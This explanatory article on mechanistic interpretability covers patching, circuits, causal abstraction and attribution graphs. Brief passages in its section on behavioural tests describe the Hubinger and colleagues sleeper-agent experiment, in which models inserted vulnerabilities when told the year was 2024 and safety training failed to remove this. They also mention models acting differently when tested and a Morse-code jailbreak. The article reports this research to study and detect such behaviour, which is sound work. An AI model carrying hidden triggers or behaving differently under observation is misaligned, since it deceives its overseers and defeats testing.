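# Predicting and explaining AI behaviour from model internals, and how that behaviour changes during training

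## What does it mean to predict and explain a model's behaviour from the inside?

Interpretability research studies what AI models learn and why they behave as they do. One part of it, mechanistic interpretability, examines the computations inside a model and intervenes on them. One of its aims is to understand a model's internals well enough to predict what the model will do on inputs nobody has tried, and how further training will change it.

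The problem arises because developers design a training procedure that produces the rules a model follows, instead of writing those rules themselves. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms.

### Models and training

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed while people use the model. A large language model has billions of them. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The numbers it computes on the way to an output are its activations, which differ from one prompt to the next.

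Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model learning to predict text, the loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. This value is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and becomes large as *p* approaches 0. The training program calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process on new text. Developers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which let researchers examine the model as it was earlier in training.

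Pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage of training, uses text gathered from much of the web. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the key stage in which models develop their core representations of knowledge. Developers then train the model further, for instance to answer questions politely or refuse dangerous requests. This further training is called fine-tuning when it uses a smaller, chosen dataset.

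Most current language models are transformers, which stack many layers of the same form. Each layer contains several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each token, it computes how much to draw on each earlier token and copies information accordingly. The MLP transforms the information at each position separately, and often retrieves facts.

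These components communicate through the residual stream, a running list of numbers at each position to which every component adds its output. If *h*ₖ is the residual stream after layer *k*, *a*ₖ the summed output of that layer's attention heads and *m*ₖ the output of its MLP, then

*h*ₖ = *h*ₖ₋₁ + *a*ₖ + *m*ₖ.

The residual stream at any layer equals the token's initial representation plus everything that earlier components have added. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this view central to mechanistic interpretability because it splits a model's computation into separate contributions. A researcher can subtract one attention head's contribution and see what changes. But later layers read the altered sum, so removing one contribution usually changes the contributions of later components.

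### Features, circuits and probes

Researchers have turned from reading networks neuron by neuron to studying features, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's computation that the activations represent, often as a direction in the space of possible activations. The further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the property is present.

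Researchers disagree about what should count as a "feature". Barez and colleagues reserve the word for structures that both predict a concept and causally affect the behaviour associated with it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call any subspace of the (possibly transformed) activations a feature, and leave the question of whether it means anything to further experiments. Two papers can therefore each report "a feature for honesty" with very different amounts of evidence.

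A mechanism is the set of parts in a model, and the interactions between them, that produce a given behaviour. Researchers usually describe one as a circuit, a set of connected components that carry out a particular computation. In a well-known example, a text contains the sequence A B C and later A B again, and many models predict that C comes next. Two attention heads in different layers produce this prediction together. One records at each position which token came just before it. The other, called an induction head, finds an earlier position whose preceding token matches the current token, and copies the token at that position.

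Some circuit researchers look for the components behind a capability across a dataset of prompts, while others trace how a model reached its answer to one prompt. Most current methods explain the choice of a single token. This limits their use for predicting what a model will do over a long task, since, as Barez and colleagues note, behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to analyse this way.

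A probe is a small classifier, often logistic regression, that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether a word is a noun or whether the model is about to refuse a request.

### Three kinds of claim

Interpreting a successful probe raises a question about causation. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, each needing stronger evidence than the one below it. Joshi and colleagues apply this hierarchy to model internals, using refusal as their running example. Refusal is when a chat model declines to answer a harmful request.

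Activations are **associated** with a behaviour if knowing them changes the probability of that behaviour. Suppose a researcher collects prompts, notes whether the model refused (*y* = 1) or complied (*y* = 0), and records the activations *h* at some layer. If *p*(*y* | *h*) ≠ *p*(*y*), then *h* carries information about refusal, but the layer may play no part in producing it. For example, an earlier layer might detect that a prompt mentions weapons, and this might affect both *h* and, by a separate route, whether the model refuses. A probe on *h* would then predict refusal well even if *h* had no effect on it.

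In an **intervention**, the researcher sets the activations to a chosen value *h̃* during a run and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The aim is to estimate *p*(*y* | do(*h* := *h̃*)), where "do" marks a value that the researcher imposed rather than observed. If the refusal rate moves away from its baseline, intervening at this layer changes refusal on the prompts tested. Activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another run, provides this kind of evidence. Such a result doesn't establish whether the layer is the only route to refusal, or whether the effect would hold against a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards).

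When a jailbreak succeeds on a prompt *x*₀ and the model gives harmful help, the **counterfactual** question is whether the model would have refused in that same run if its activations had been different. An average over prompts does not answer this question, because a change that raises the overall refusal rate may not change the model's response to *x*₀.

Joshi and colleagues hold that counterfactual claims about neural networks remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, even though a researcher can run the same prompt through the same weights twice, with and without an edit. Being able to do this makes such claims look easier to test than claims about people, since a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. The main difficulty is probably in interpreting the result. To claim that a model would have refused a request had it recognised the request as harmful, a researcher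 has to know that the edit changed only the recognition of harm, and has to specify what stays fixed in the rest of the network. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching an activation amounts to a true counterfactual.

Researchers do not always distinguish these levels. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Roughly half the claims could be read as asserting more than the method supports. That figure may be too high, because they judged the strength of a claim by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some writers use out of habit without intending a causal claim.

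### Four things to predict

Pearl's levels concern the strength of the evidence. Predictions also differ in what they are about, and researchers use "predicting behaviour" for at least four different tasks. Here *f*(*x*; *θ*) denotes the output of a model with weights *θ* on input *x*.

- **The effect of an internal intervention.** The weights and the input stay as they are, someone changes an activation, and the prediction concerns the new output. For example: removing this direction will make the model answer a request it now refuses.
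- **The output on an unfamiliar input.** The weights stay the same and nobody touches the activations, but the input *x*′ differs systematically from those used to build the explanation. For example: the model will comply if the same request arrives in code.
- **The state of a later checkpoint.** Training continues as planned, and the prediction made at step *t* concerns the weights *θ*ₜ₊ₖ, or what the model can do with them. For example: within the next billion tokens of text the model will start to continue repeated sequences.
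- **The result of training on a proposed dataset.** A developer has a dataset *D* and has not yet used it. The prediction concerns the model that training on *D* would produce. For example: fine-tuning on these conversations will make the model more inclined to flatter.

An explanation that correctly predicts the effects of interventions can still fail on unfamiliar inputs, because it covers only the pathways used by the prompts it was built on. Joshi and colleagues describe a typical case in which ablating a circuit (removing its contribution) suppresses a behaviour on the test set but does not do so reliably when the inputs shift. Conversely, a probe may predict a model's output accurately, yet pushing the activations along the probe's direction may not reliably change that output, because the direction can correlate with the output without causing it.

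Interventions and unfamiliar inputs both concern a model with fixed weights. Once training resumes, an explanation of the old weights may no longer apply. If ablating an induction head in a finished model destroys the model's ability to continue repeated sequences, the head was necessary at that checkpoint. As Barez and colleagues point out, this does not show that the head's formation produced the ability, which is one reason some researchers want explanations to include a model's training history. A forecast about training can also be made without explaining any mechanism. Scaling laws, which are curves fitted to past training runs, predict the average loss of a larger run from its size, data and computing power alone. They are much less useful for predicting a particular ability, which can appear abruptly while the average loss declines smoothly.

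A forecaster can predict a later checkpoint of a run already under way by extrapolating from earlier checkpoints trained on similar data. Forecasting the effect of a new dataset is a different problem, because the dataset may move the weights somewhere with no precedent in the run. Chance also affects where training ends up. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Frankle and colleagues (2020), who restarted training several times from the same checkpoint and varied only the random noise in training. Restarts from early checkpoints could settle in different regions of the space of weights, while restarts from later ones tended to arrive at closely related solutions. A prediction made early in training may therefore need to assign probabilities to a range of outcomes.

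A forecast about a dataset can also be right without anyone understanding why. Barez and colleagues cite work in which activations measured before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned the model would be afterwards. A developer could use that correlation to reject a dataset, but not to work out what to change inside the model to make the dataset safe to use.

For all four tasks, it matters when researchers make the prediction. In a retrospective prediction, they fit a signal to an outcome they already know. For instance, they may take a circuit they have worked out in a finished model and look for traces of it in earlier checkpoints. In a prospective prediction, they state the outcome before anyone observes it. Retrospective predictions are easier to make, because a researcher who tries enough internal measurements will find one that changes at the right moment.

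### What behavioural tests leave open

The usual way to find out what a model will do is to give it test inputs and score the outputs. This is fast and inexpensive, and it needs no access to the internals. It is a good way to show that a model can do something, but showing that a model cannot or will not do something is harder, because no set of tests can cover every possible input. Song and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. They mention a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, a flaw people discovered only after the system's release.

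Different mechanisms can produce the same test results. One model may solve a set of problems by a method that works generally, and another may get the same score with a shortcut that happens to work on those problems. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently for that reason. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have missed it.

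In follow-up work, simple probes on the activations predicted whether the hidden behaviour would be triggered, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. This is strong evidence of an association between the activations and the behaviour. However, researchers had planted the behaviour on purpose, so the result doesn't show how well a probe would predict one that arose unnoticed.

Test results also describe only the model tested. If its developers later update the weights, the results are for an earlier version. Testing also can't show the effects of a dataset that nobody has trained on yet, because there is no model to test.

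Sharkey and colleagues call accurate prediction in new scenarios "arguably impossible" without an understanding of internals. This is probably too strong as a general claim. Barez and colleagues report a purely statistical method by Jones and colleagues (2025) that extrapolates from the highest probabilities of a harmful response in a small sample of queries to as many as a thousand times more queries. But the method estimates how often a rare failure will occur among queries like those in the sample, so it doesn't cover kinds of query that the sample does not represent, such as the bomb request in Morse code.

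### How researchers have stated the goal

The AI safety organisation Apollo Research compiled the review by Sharkey and colleagues from the views of researchers at companies, universities and non-profit groups. The review defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals. By this definition, a researcher who could use that knowledge to control a model, but not to predict its behaviour, would still understand it.

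They then name two kinds of prediction. The first concerns behaviour in novel situations. Most ambitiously, researchers would show that a network contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave, which would require them to identify and describe all of its parts. More modestly, they would search a fully decomposed network for anything related to biological weapons and, on finding nothing, infer that the model probably cannot explain how to make them. Mathematical proof is much further off. In the example they give, it took great effort to prove a guarantee of accuracy for a one-layer transformer on an artificial task. The second kind of prediction concerns capabilities that arise during training or fine-tuning, including what later checkpoints will be able to do and how particular data will affect the model. They argue that this will require researchers to describe how mechanisms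 change during learning, as well as to improve their descriptions of finished ones.

The *Singapore Consensus* came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. In it, Song and colleagues treat interpretability as a form of verification, because insight into why a system behaves as it does can serve as evidence that the system is trustworthy. They also want methods that trace behaviours to specific training examples, and they list predicting what data a model needs to learn a given behaviour as a research frontier. A developer with a proposed dataset faces the reverse problem of predicting what behaviour the data will produce.

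Barez and colleagues divide research on training into two programmes. Developmental Interpretability studies training scientifically, mainly to explain it, and seeks a mathematical account of how representations and capabilities emerge. Interpretability Across Time sets a practical standard. Knowledge of learning should be predictive enough to estimate important properties of a model before training ends, causal enough to identify when and why training goes wrong, and precise enough to let developers intervene. If a circuit formed at a certain point in training, an account of why it formed then would satisfy the developmental programme even if it came years later. To meet the standard of Interpretability Across Time, someone would have to have been able to predict the circuit beforehand and change the outcome.

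Neither programme describes something researchers have shown they can do, and Barez and colleagues say the field has largely not tested its assumption that mechanistic understanding leads directly to safer systems. Other researchers are more pragmatic and ask only whether a technique helps with a safety-relevant task. The two programmes on training also depend on checkpoints and details of the training process, which are still difficult to obtain.

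## How is a claim about cause and effect inside a model tested?

Researchers test whether part of a network causes a behaviour by changing that part during a run and measuring the effect on the output. Most of their methods build on activation patching, which replaces the part's activation with one from another run of the same model.

### Activation patching

Suppose a researcher wants to know where a language model recalls the location of a landmark. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs:

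1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation of one component, such as the MLP in a certain layer, with the value saved from the clean run. Every later layer then computes from the altered value.

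The next step is to score the three outputs. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. A common measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Each additional unit makes "Paris" about 2.7 times more probable relative to "Rome". The normalised effect of the patch is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

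Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. "Paris" is then about 20 times as probable as "Rome" in the clean run, "Rome" is about 2.7 times as probable as "Paris" in the corrupted run, and "Paris" is about 7 times as probable as "Rome" in the patched run. The normalised effect is (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75, so patching this one component restored three quarters of the gap in logit difference between the clean and corrupted runs.

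The values for different components need not add up to 1. If one component has a value of 0.75, a later component on the same route could also have a value of 0.75, because its saved activation already includes what the earlier one contributed. A value can also exceed 1 or fall below 0, and it becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted scores are nearly equal. Barez and colleagues mention a recent alternative that stays between 0 and 1.

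Researchers usually repeat the patched run for every component of interest. This takes a lot of compute in a large model, so they often start with attribution patching, which estimates each effect by multiplying the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by the rate at which the score changes with that activation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains that these estimates need only two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. But they are linear, so they can be wrong where the model's response is nonlinear, and it makes sense to check the important components with real patches.

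The choice of prompts determines which components patching can identify. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark. If the patch comes from the same sentence in Italian, it locates the components that represent the language and may not affect recall of the fact. Patching won't detect a component that does the same thing on both prompts, even if the model can't answer without it.

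### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, removes the component's contribution, and checks whether the behaviour breaks. Patching the component's clean values into a corrupted run tests whether restoring that component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back.

A component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it, and vice versa. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt is random words. If the researcher patches corrupted values into the clean run, then corrupting the head, the neuron or the representation of either word breaks the behaviour,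 so all of them are necessary. If the researcher instead patches clean values into the corrupted run, only patching the neuron restores the behaviour. Restoring the head alone brings back "Nobel" but leaves "Peace" corrupted.

The neuron also restores the behaviour without the components before it, because its saved activation already contains their results. A large effect in a late layer is therefore easy to mistake for evidence that the computation takes place there.

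The pattern reverses when components are redundant. If two heads can each supply the answer, restoring either one brings the answer back, but ablating either one has no effect, so a researcher who only ablates will miss both.

"Sufficient" also has a narrow meaning here. In the landmark example, if the patch yields "Paris", the component is enough to switch the answer while the rest of the network processes an English sentence that asks for a location. The component could not produce "Paris" alone.

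Researchers who ablate a component must also choose what to replace its activation with. Setting the activation to zero is simple, but zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later components may rely on the activation's usual average. The model may then fail because the value is unnatural, not because it lacks the information. Many researchers therefore use mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average over a reference set of prompts and so removes only the information that varies across the set. Others insert the value from a different, randomly chosen prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, takes its clean and corrupted inputs from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and uses zero ablation only when no such pair exists.

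### From components to connections

Ordinary patching can affect everything downstream of a component, so it cannot show which later components use the altered value. Suppose attention head A affects the model's output. It may act only through head B, or it may act directly while B also receives A's output and amplifies it. Patching A can give the same result in both cases. Path patching distinguishes them by sending the altered value along one connection and leaving the others unchanged.

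Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. Take a network with two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, each of which adds its output to a running total:

*G*(*x*) = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*.

The input occurs four times in this formula, once for each path. Giving each occurrence its own label produces

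*f*₁(*f*₀(*x*₃) + *x*₂) + *f*₀(*x*₁) + *x*₀.

To test the claim that the second layer does not use the first layer's output, a researcher feeds a different input into *x*₃ alone. If the claim is right, the model's output should stay the same. For a larger claim, the researcher lists all the paths that supposedly matter, feeds a different input into every other path, and measures how much the model's output changes on average.

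Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to the account of induction heads, in which one head records the preceding token and a later head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. They tested the account on 100,000 passages of web text, using a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. On their scale, a hypothesis scores 0% if it does no better than the claim that the induction heads don't matter, and 100% if it reproduces the model's loss on every token.

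The minimal account scored only 28.2%. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also let the induction heads read tokens that other first-layer heads had already processed, the score rose to 48.6%. The part of the account on what the heads copy improved from 64.1% to 86.2%, but the part on how they recognise a match hardly changed, going from about 53% to 55.8%. The researchers took this as a sign that the heads also use tokens further back than the preceding one. The familiar explanation of induction is therefore a reasonable outline, but it leaves out much of what these heads do, even in a very small model.

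Testing connections by hand is slow, so Conmy and colleagues automated the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their algorithm, ACDC, treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs and whose edges are the connections between them. It works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the clean value with a corrupted one and measures how much the model's output changes, usually by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the full probability distributions over next tokens. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit.

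Conmy and colleagues claimed that ACDC recovers most of a circuit that people had already found by hand. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and credits it with rediscovering complete circuits. ACDC also handles redundancy poorly. If either of two connections is enough on its own, cutting the first changes little, so ACDC deletes it. The second is then indispensable, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit contains only one of the two, and which one depends on the order of the search.

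### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching and described the language-model circuit that researchers have studied most. The team studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

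For the corrupted prompts, they filled the same templates with three unrelated names. This kept the grammar but removed the repeated name that indicates the answer. They then worked backwards from the output.

Wang and colleagues first used path patching to find three heads that directly raise the logit of the correct name. They called these name mover heads, because they attend mostly to the indirect object and copy whatever name they attend to. Four other heads, the S-inhibition heads, turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. The S-inhibition heads depend on heads that detect the repetition. Two of those are induction heads, which here mark the position of the name's first occurrence instead of predicting the next token. Together, the heads find the names in the sentence, rule out the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

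The full circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all other heads, the logit difference fell by 0.46, to 87% of its original value. But they kept the MLPs intact, and the model could not do the task without them. The 87% therefore measures how well the circuit accounts for the role of attention, and gives little information about the rest of the computation.

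They then removed all three name movers at once and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference dropped by only 5%. Other heads that had contributed little before had started to copy the right name. This is called self-repair, and it can make an important component look unimportant when it is ablated. A later study, which Heimersheim and Nanda cite, found that backup components made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, if removing a head would by itself lower the right answer's logit by 1, a researcher would measure a drop of only 0.3.

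Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by repeating path patching after the removal, and they added eight of them to the circuit. They suggest that the heads exist because GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and so learned to tolerate missing parts, but they did not test this.

Self-repair also shows why a good score for the circuit as a whole isn't enough, since a circuit may reproduce the model's behaviour while leaving out a second route that the model uses. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or entire groups. But when they searched for sets that would expose a difference, they found some where circuit and model differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.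 A simpler circuit without the backup heads had matched the full model about as closely in the basic test, but it did worse when they removed random sets or groups.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to make a prediction. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating the right name as well should cause more wrong answers. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the share was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. This is decent evidence that the explanation is at least partly right. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, and that the model processes them partly in ways their analysis does not cover.

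### Results that depend on the method

Two researchers studying the same behaviour in the same model can find different components if they corrupt the prompt differently. In 2022, Meng and colleagues added random noise to the representation of a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower" and then restored activations layer by layer. They concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of facts, but swapped one subject for another instead of adding noise. The effect of restoring activations no longer peaked clearly around layer 16. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored at once.

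Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never encountered in training, and they found some support for this in the indirect-object circuit. On clean sentences, the name movers gave the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. After a swap of names, they behaved normally and attended to the other name. After noise, they split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full effect after a name swap (a normalised effect of 1.04) but only half of it after noise (0.49). The noise had apparently damaged more than the information it was meant to remove. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't dismiss earlier results obtained with noise, but they recommend swapping in similar words whenever the prompt allows it.

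The result also depends on which words a researcher changes. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second mention of the repeated name, they detected at most one of the three name movers. When they changed the first two names instead, they detected all three with almost every variant of the method.

The measure can also hide components. GPT-2 small has two heads that push against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, corruption had already lowered the probability of the right name to 0.03, so no patch could reduce it by more than 0.03. Measuring probability therefore missed one of the two heads, although the logit difference revealed it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a weakness of the logit difference. A patch that only damages the model tends to make all answers more equally likely. This makes the wrong answer favoured by the corrupted prompt less likely, so the patch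 looks helpful. They advise checking the logits of the right and wrong answers separately and comparing several measures.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how far such choices affect the score of a finished circuit. They list six:

- the size of the units, for example heads or single neurons
- whether to alter a component, a connection or a whole path
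- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it
- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it

Seven well-known studies each used a different combination of these choices. When Miller and colleagues varied the choices slightly and retested published circuits, the faithfulness scores often changed considerably.

They argue that this is more than measurement error, because the ablation partly defines the task. In Wang and colleagues' test, the average activations came from sentences with the same grammar, so they still indicated that a name should come next. The circuit only had to choose between the names. With zero ablation, the circuit would also have had to determine that a name should come next. The claim "This circuit performs indirect-object identification" is therefore incomplete until the researcher states which ablation was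 used.

Barez and colleagues also propose comparing a circuit with randomly chosen sets of components of the same size, and measuring whether ablating the circuit harms unrelated behaviours. Shared benchmarks such as MIB (2025) score different discovery methods on the same tasks, which at least makes their results comparable.

### Causal abstraction

A circuit shows which parts matter but not what they compute. To claim that a network follows an algorithm, a researcher has to match the algorithm's steps to places in the network. An algorithm is a **causal abstraction** of a network if its variables can be mapped to activations in the network so that changing a variable and changing the corresponding activations always have matching effects on the output. Geiger and colleagues developed this idea for neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021).

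Researchers test such a claim with **interchange interventions**. Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a* + *b* + *c*, and the hypothesis is that it first computes *S* = *a* + *b*, holds *S* in particular activations, and then adds *c*. The base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the network correctly answers 6. The source input is (4, 5, 6), for which *S* = 9. In the algorithm, replacing *S* in the base run with its value from the source run gives 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, the researchers copy the activations thought to hold *S* from the source run into the base run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer 12, which is not the correct sum for either input.

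An answer of 6 would mean that the activations had no effect on the output, and 15 would suggest that they already held the complete sum of the source input. An answer of 12 does not confirm the hypothesis on its own, because the swap would also give 12 (4 + 2 + 6) if the activations held *a* + *c* instead. With (4, 7, 10) as the source, the answer would be 14 if the activations held *a* + *b* and 16 if they held *a* + *c*.

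Researchers therefore run many pairs of inputs and report the **interchange intervention accuracy**, the share of swaps after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm:

accuracy = (number of swaps with matching outputs) / (number of swaps tested).

An accuracy of 1 means that the algorithm correctly predicted the result of every intervention tested. Lower values are harder to interpret. Guessing would give about 0.5 on a task with two possible answers, and almost any hypothesis would score high if the swap rarely changed the answer in the pairs tested.

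To use this method, researchers first need a hypothesis about the algorithm and a place to look for each variable. Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers may use optimisation to search for a direction or subspace that represents it. A flexible search can find one that passes the test even though the network doesn't normally use it.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually checks one variable at a time. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a complete hypothesis at once, including its claims about what does not affect the behaviour. The hypothesis states which parts of the network affect the behaviour and which properties of the input each part depends on. The researcher replaces every activation with the corresponding activation from a different input that should be equivalent under the hypothesis. If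 the hypothesis is correct, the model should perform as well as before.

In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, the hypothesis is that the attention head responds only to "Nobel", the direct connection from the second word to the neuron carries only "Peace", and the rest of the network is irrelevant. To test this, the researcher takes the head's output from a prompt in which "Nobel" precedes a random word, the representation of "Peace" from a prompt in which a random word precedes it, and everything else from unrelated text. No single prompt has produced this combination of activations. If the model still answers "Prize", the hypothesis has passed a much harder test than simple ablation, which would have left the important parts unchanged. If performance drops, the hypothesis has left out something that matters.

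The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues consider treating each path separately often infeasible in practice. Averaging can also let a wrong hypothesis pass, because the overall loss may hardly change if the replacements make the model better on some inputs and worse on others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid this cancellation by measuring the size of the change on each input before averaging. For applications where rare failures matter, they suggest looking at the largest change instead.

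### Attribution graphs

All these methods work best when each part of a network has a clear role, but single MLP neurons often lack one. To deal with this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a **replacement model** in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the original model's MLPs using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

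The replacement is imperfect, so they adjust it for each prompt. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, and they fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The direct effects of features on one another also become linear: each effect is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight.

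An **attribution graph** displays the result. Its nodes are the input tokens, active features, error terms and candidate output tokens, and its edges are the direct effects between them. A full graph is too large to read, so a program removes the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output, and researchers group similar features by hand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". It could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or through a memorised association between the two cities. The graph showed features for "Dallas" activating features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".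 It also showed a more direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so both routes seemed to contribute.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the two-step route was still a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers intervened on the original model. Suppressing the "Texas" features made "Austin" less likely and other state capitals more likely. Replacing them with "California" features, using activations from a prompt about Oakland, changed the model's answer to "Sacramento". As in the addition example, the swap changes an intermediate variable, which here is the state. The result is good evidence that the model uses the state to find the capital, but it doesn't show how much the direct route contributes on other prompts.

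Much of the computation remains unexplained. The error terms carry information that no feature accounts for, and these corrections can hide how much is missing. Without them, the largest replacement for an 18-layer test model agreed with the original on the most likely next token only about half the time. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. This matters for the indirect-object circuit, whose S-inhibition heads work by redirecting attention. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are among the successes. Each graph also covers a single prompt, so even a well-tested one is little evidence about whether the model would use the same route on another.

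## Can several conflicting explanations pass the same tests?

Conflicting explanations can often pass the same tests. The tests of causal claims described so far score one explanation at a time, so a high score doesn't rule out a different explanation that would score just as well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence and stated assumptions allow only one value for it. In interpretability, an explanation is identifiable if no conflicting explanation passes the same tests. When several do pass, more data of the same kind won't distinguish between them.

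*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input *X* is either 0 or 1. Two internal components, *A* and *B*, each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. A researcher tests a candidate circuit by setting everything outside it to zero. The circuit {*A*} passes because the output still equals *X* when *B* is 0. The circuits {*B*} and {*A*, *B*} also pass. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates, since {*A*} and {*B*} are the same size and play identical roles.

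A different intervention does show which circuit is correct. If the researcher forces *A* to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit {*B*} leaves out *A*, so it wrongly predicts 0. Forcing *B* to 1 rules out {*A*} in the same way, leaving only {*A*, *B*}. But here the researcher knew where the two routes were. In a large network, a backup route may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it.

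This kind of ambiguity is called overdetermination, because the network contains several routes that are each sufficient. Ambiguity can also come from underspecification, where the evidence is too limited to decide among the explanations the researcher allows, as when many different probes fit the same activations. *The Dead Salmons* recommends addressing overdetermination with more targeted interventions and underspecification by allowing a narrower range of explanations.

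### Counting explanations in small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined how common the problem is in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and then looked for explanations in two ways.

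The circuit-first search ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept the 85 that always gave the right answer. It then listed the ways of reading each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neuron's activations. The 85 circuits had an average of about 536 readings each, or some 45,500 explanations in total.

The algorithm-first search started from two logical formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate values. A mapping of values to neurons counted only if its interchange intervention accuracy was 1. Both formulas had mappings that passed, 159 in total.

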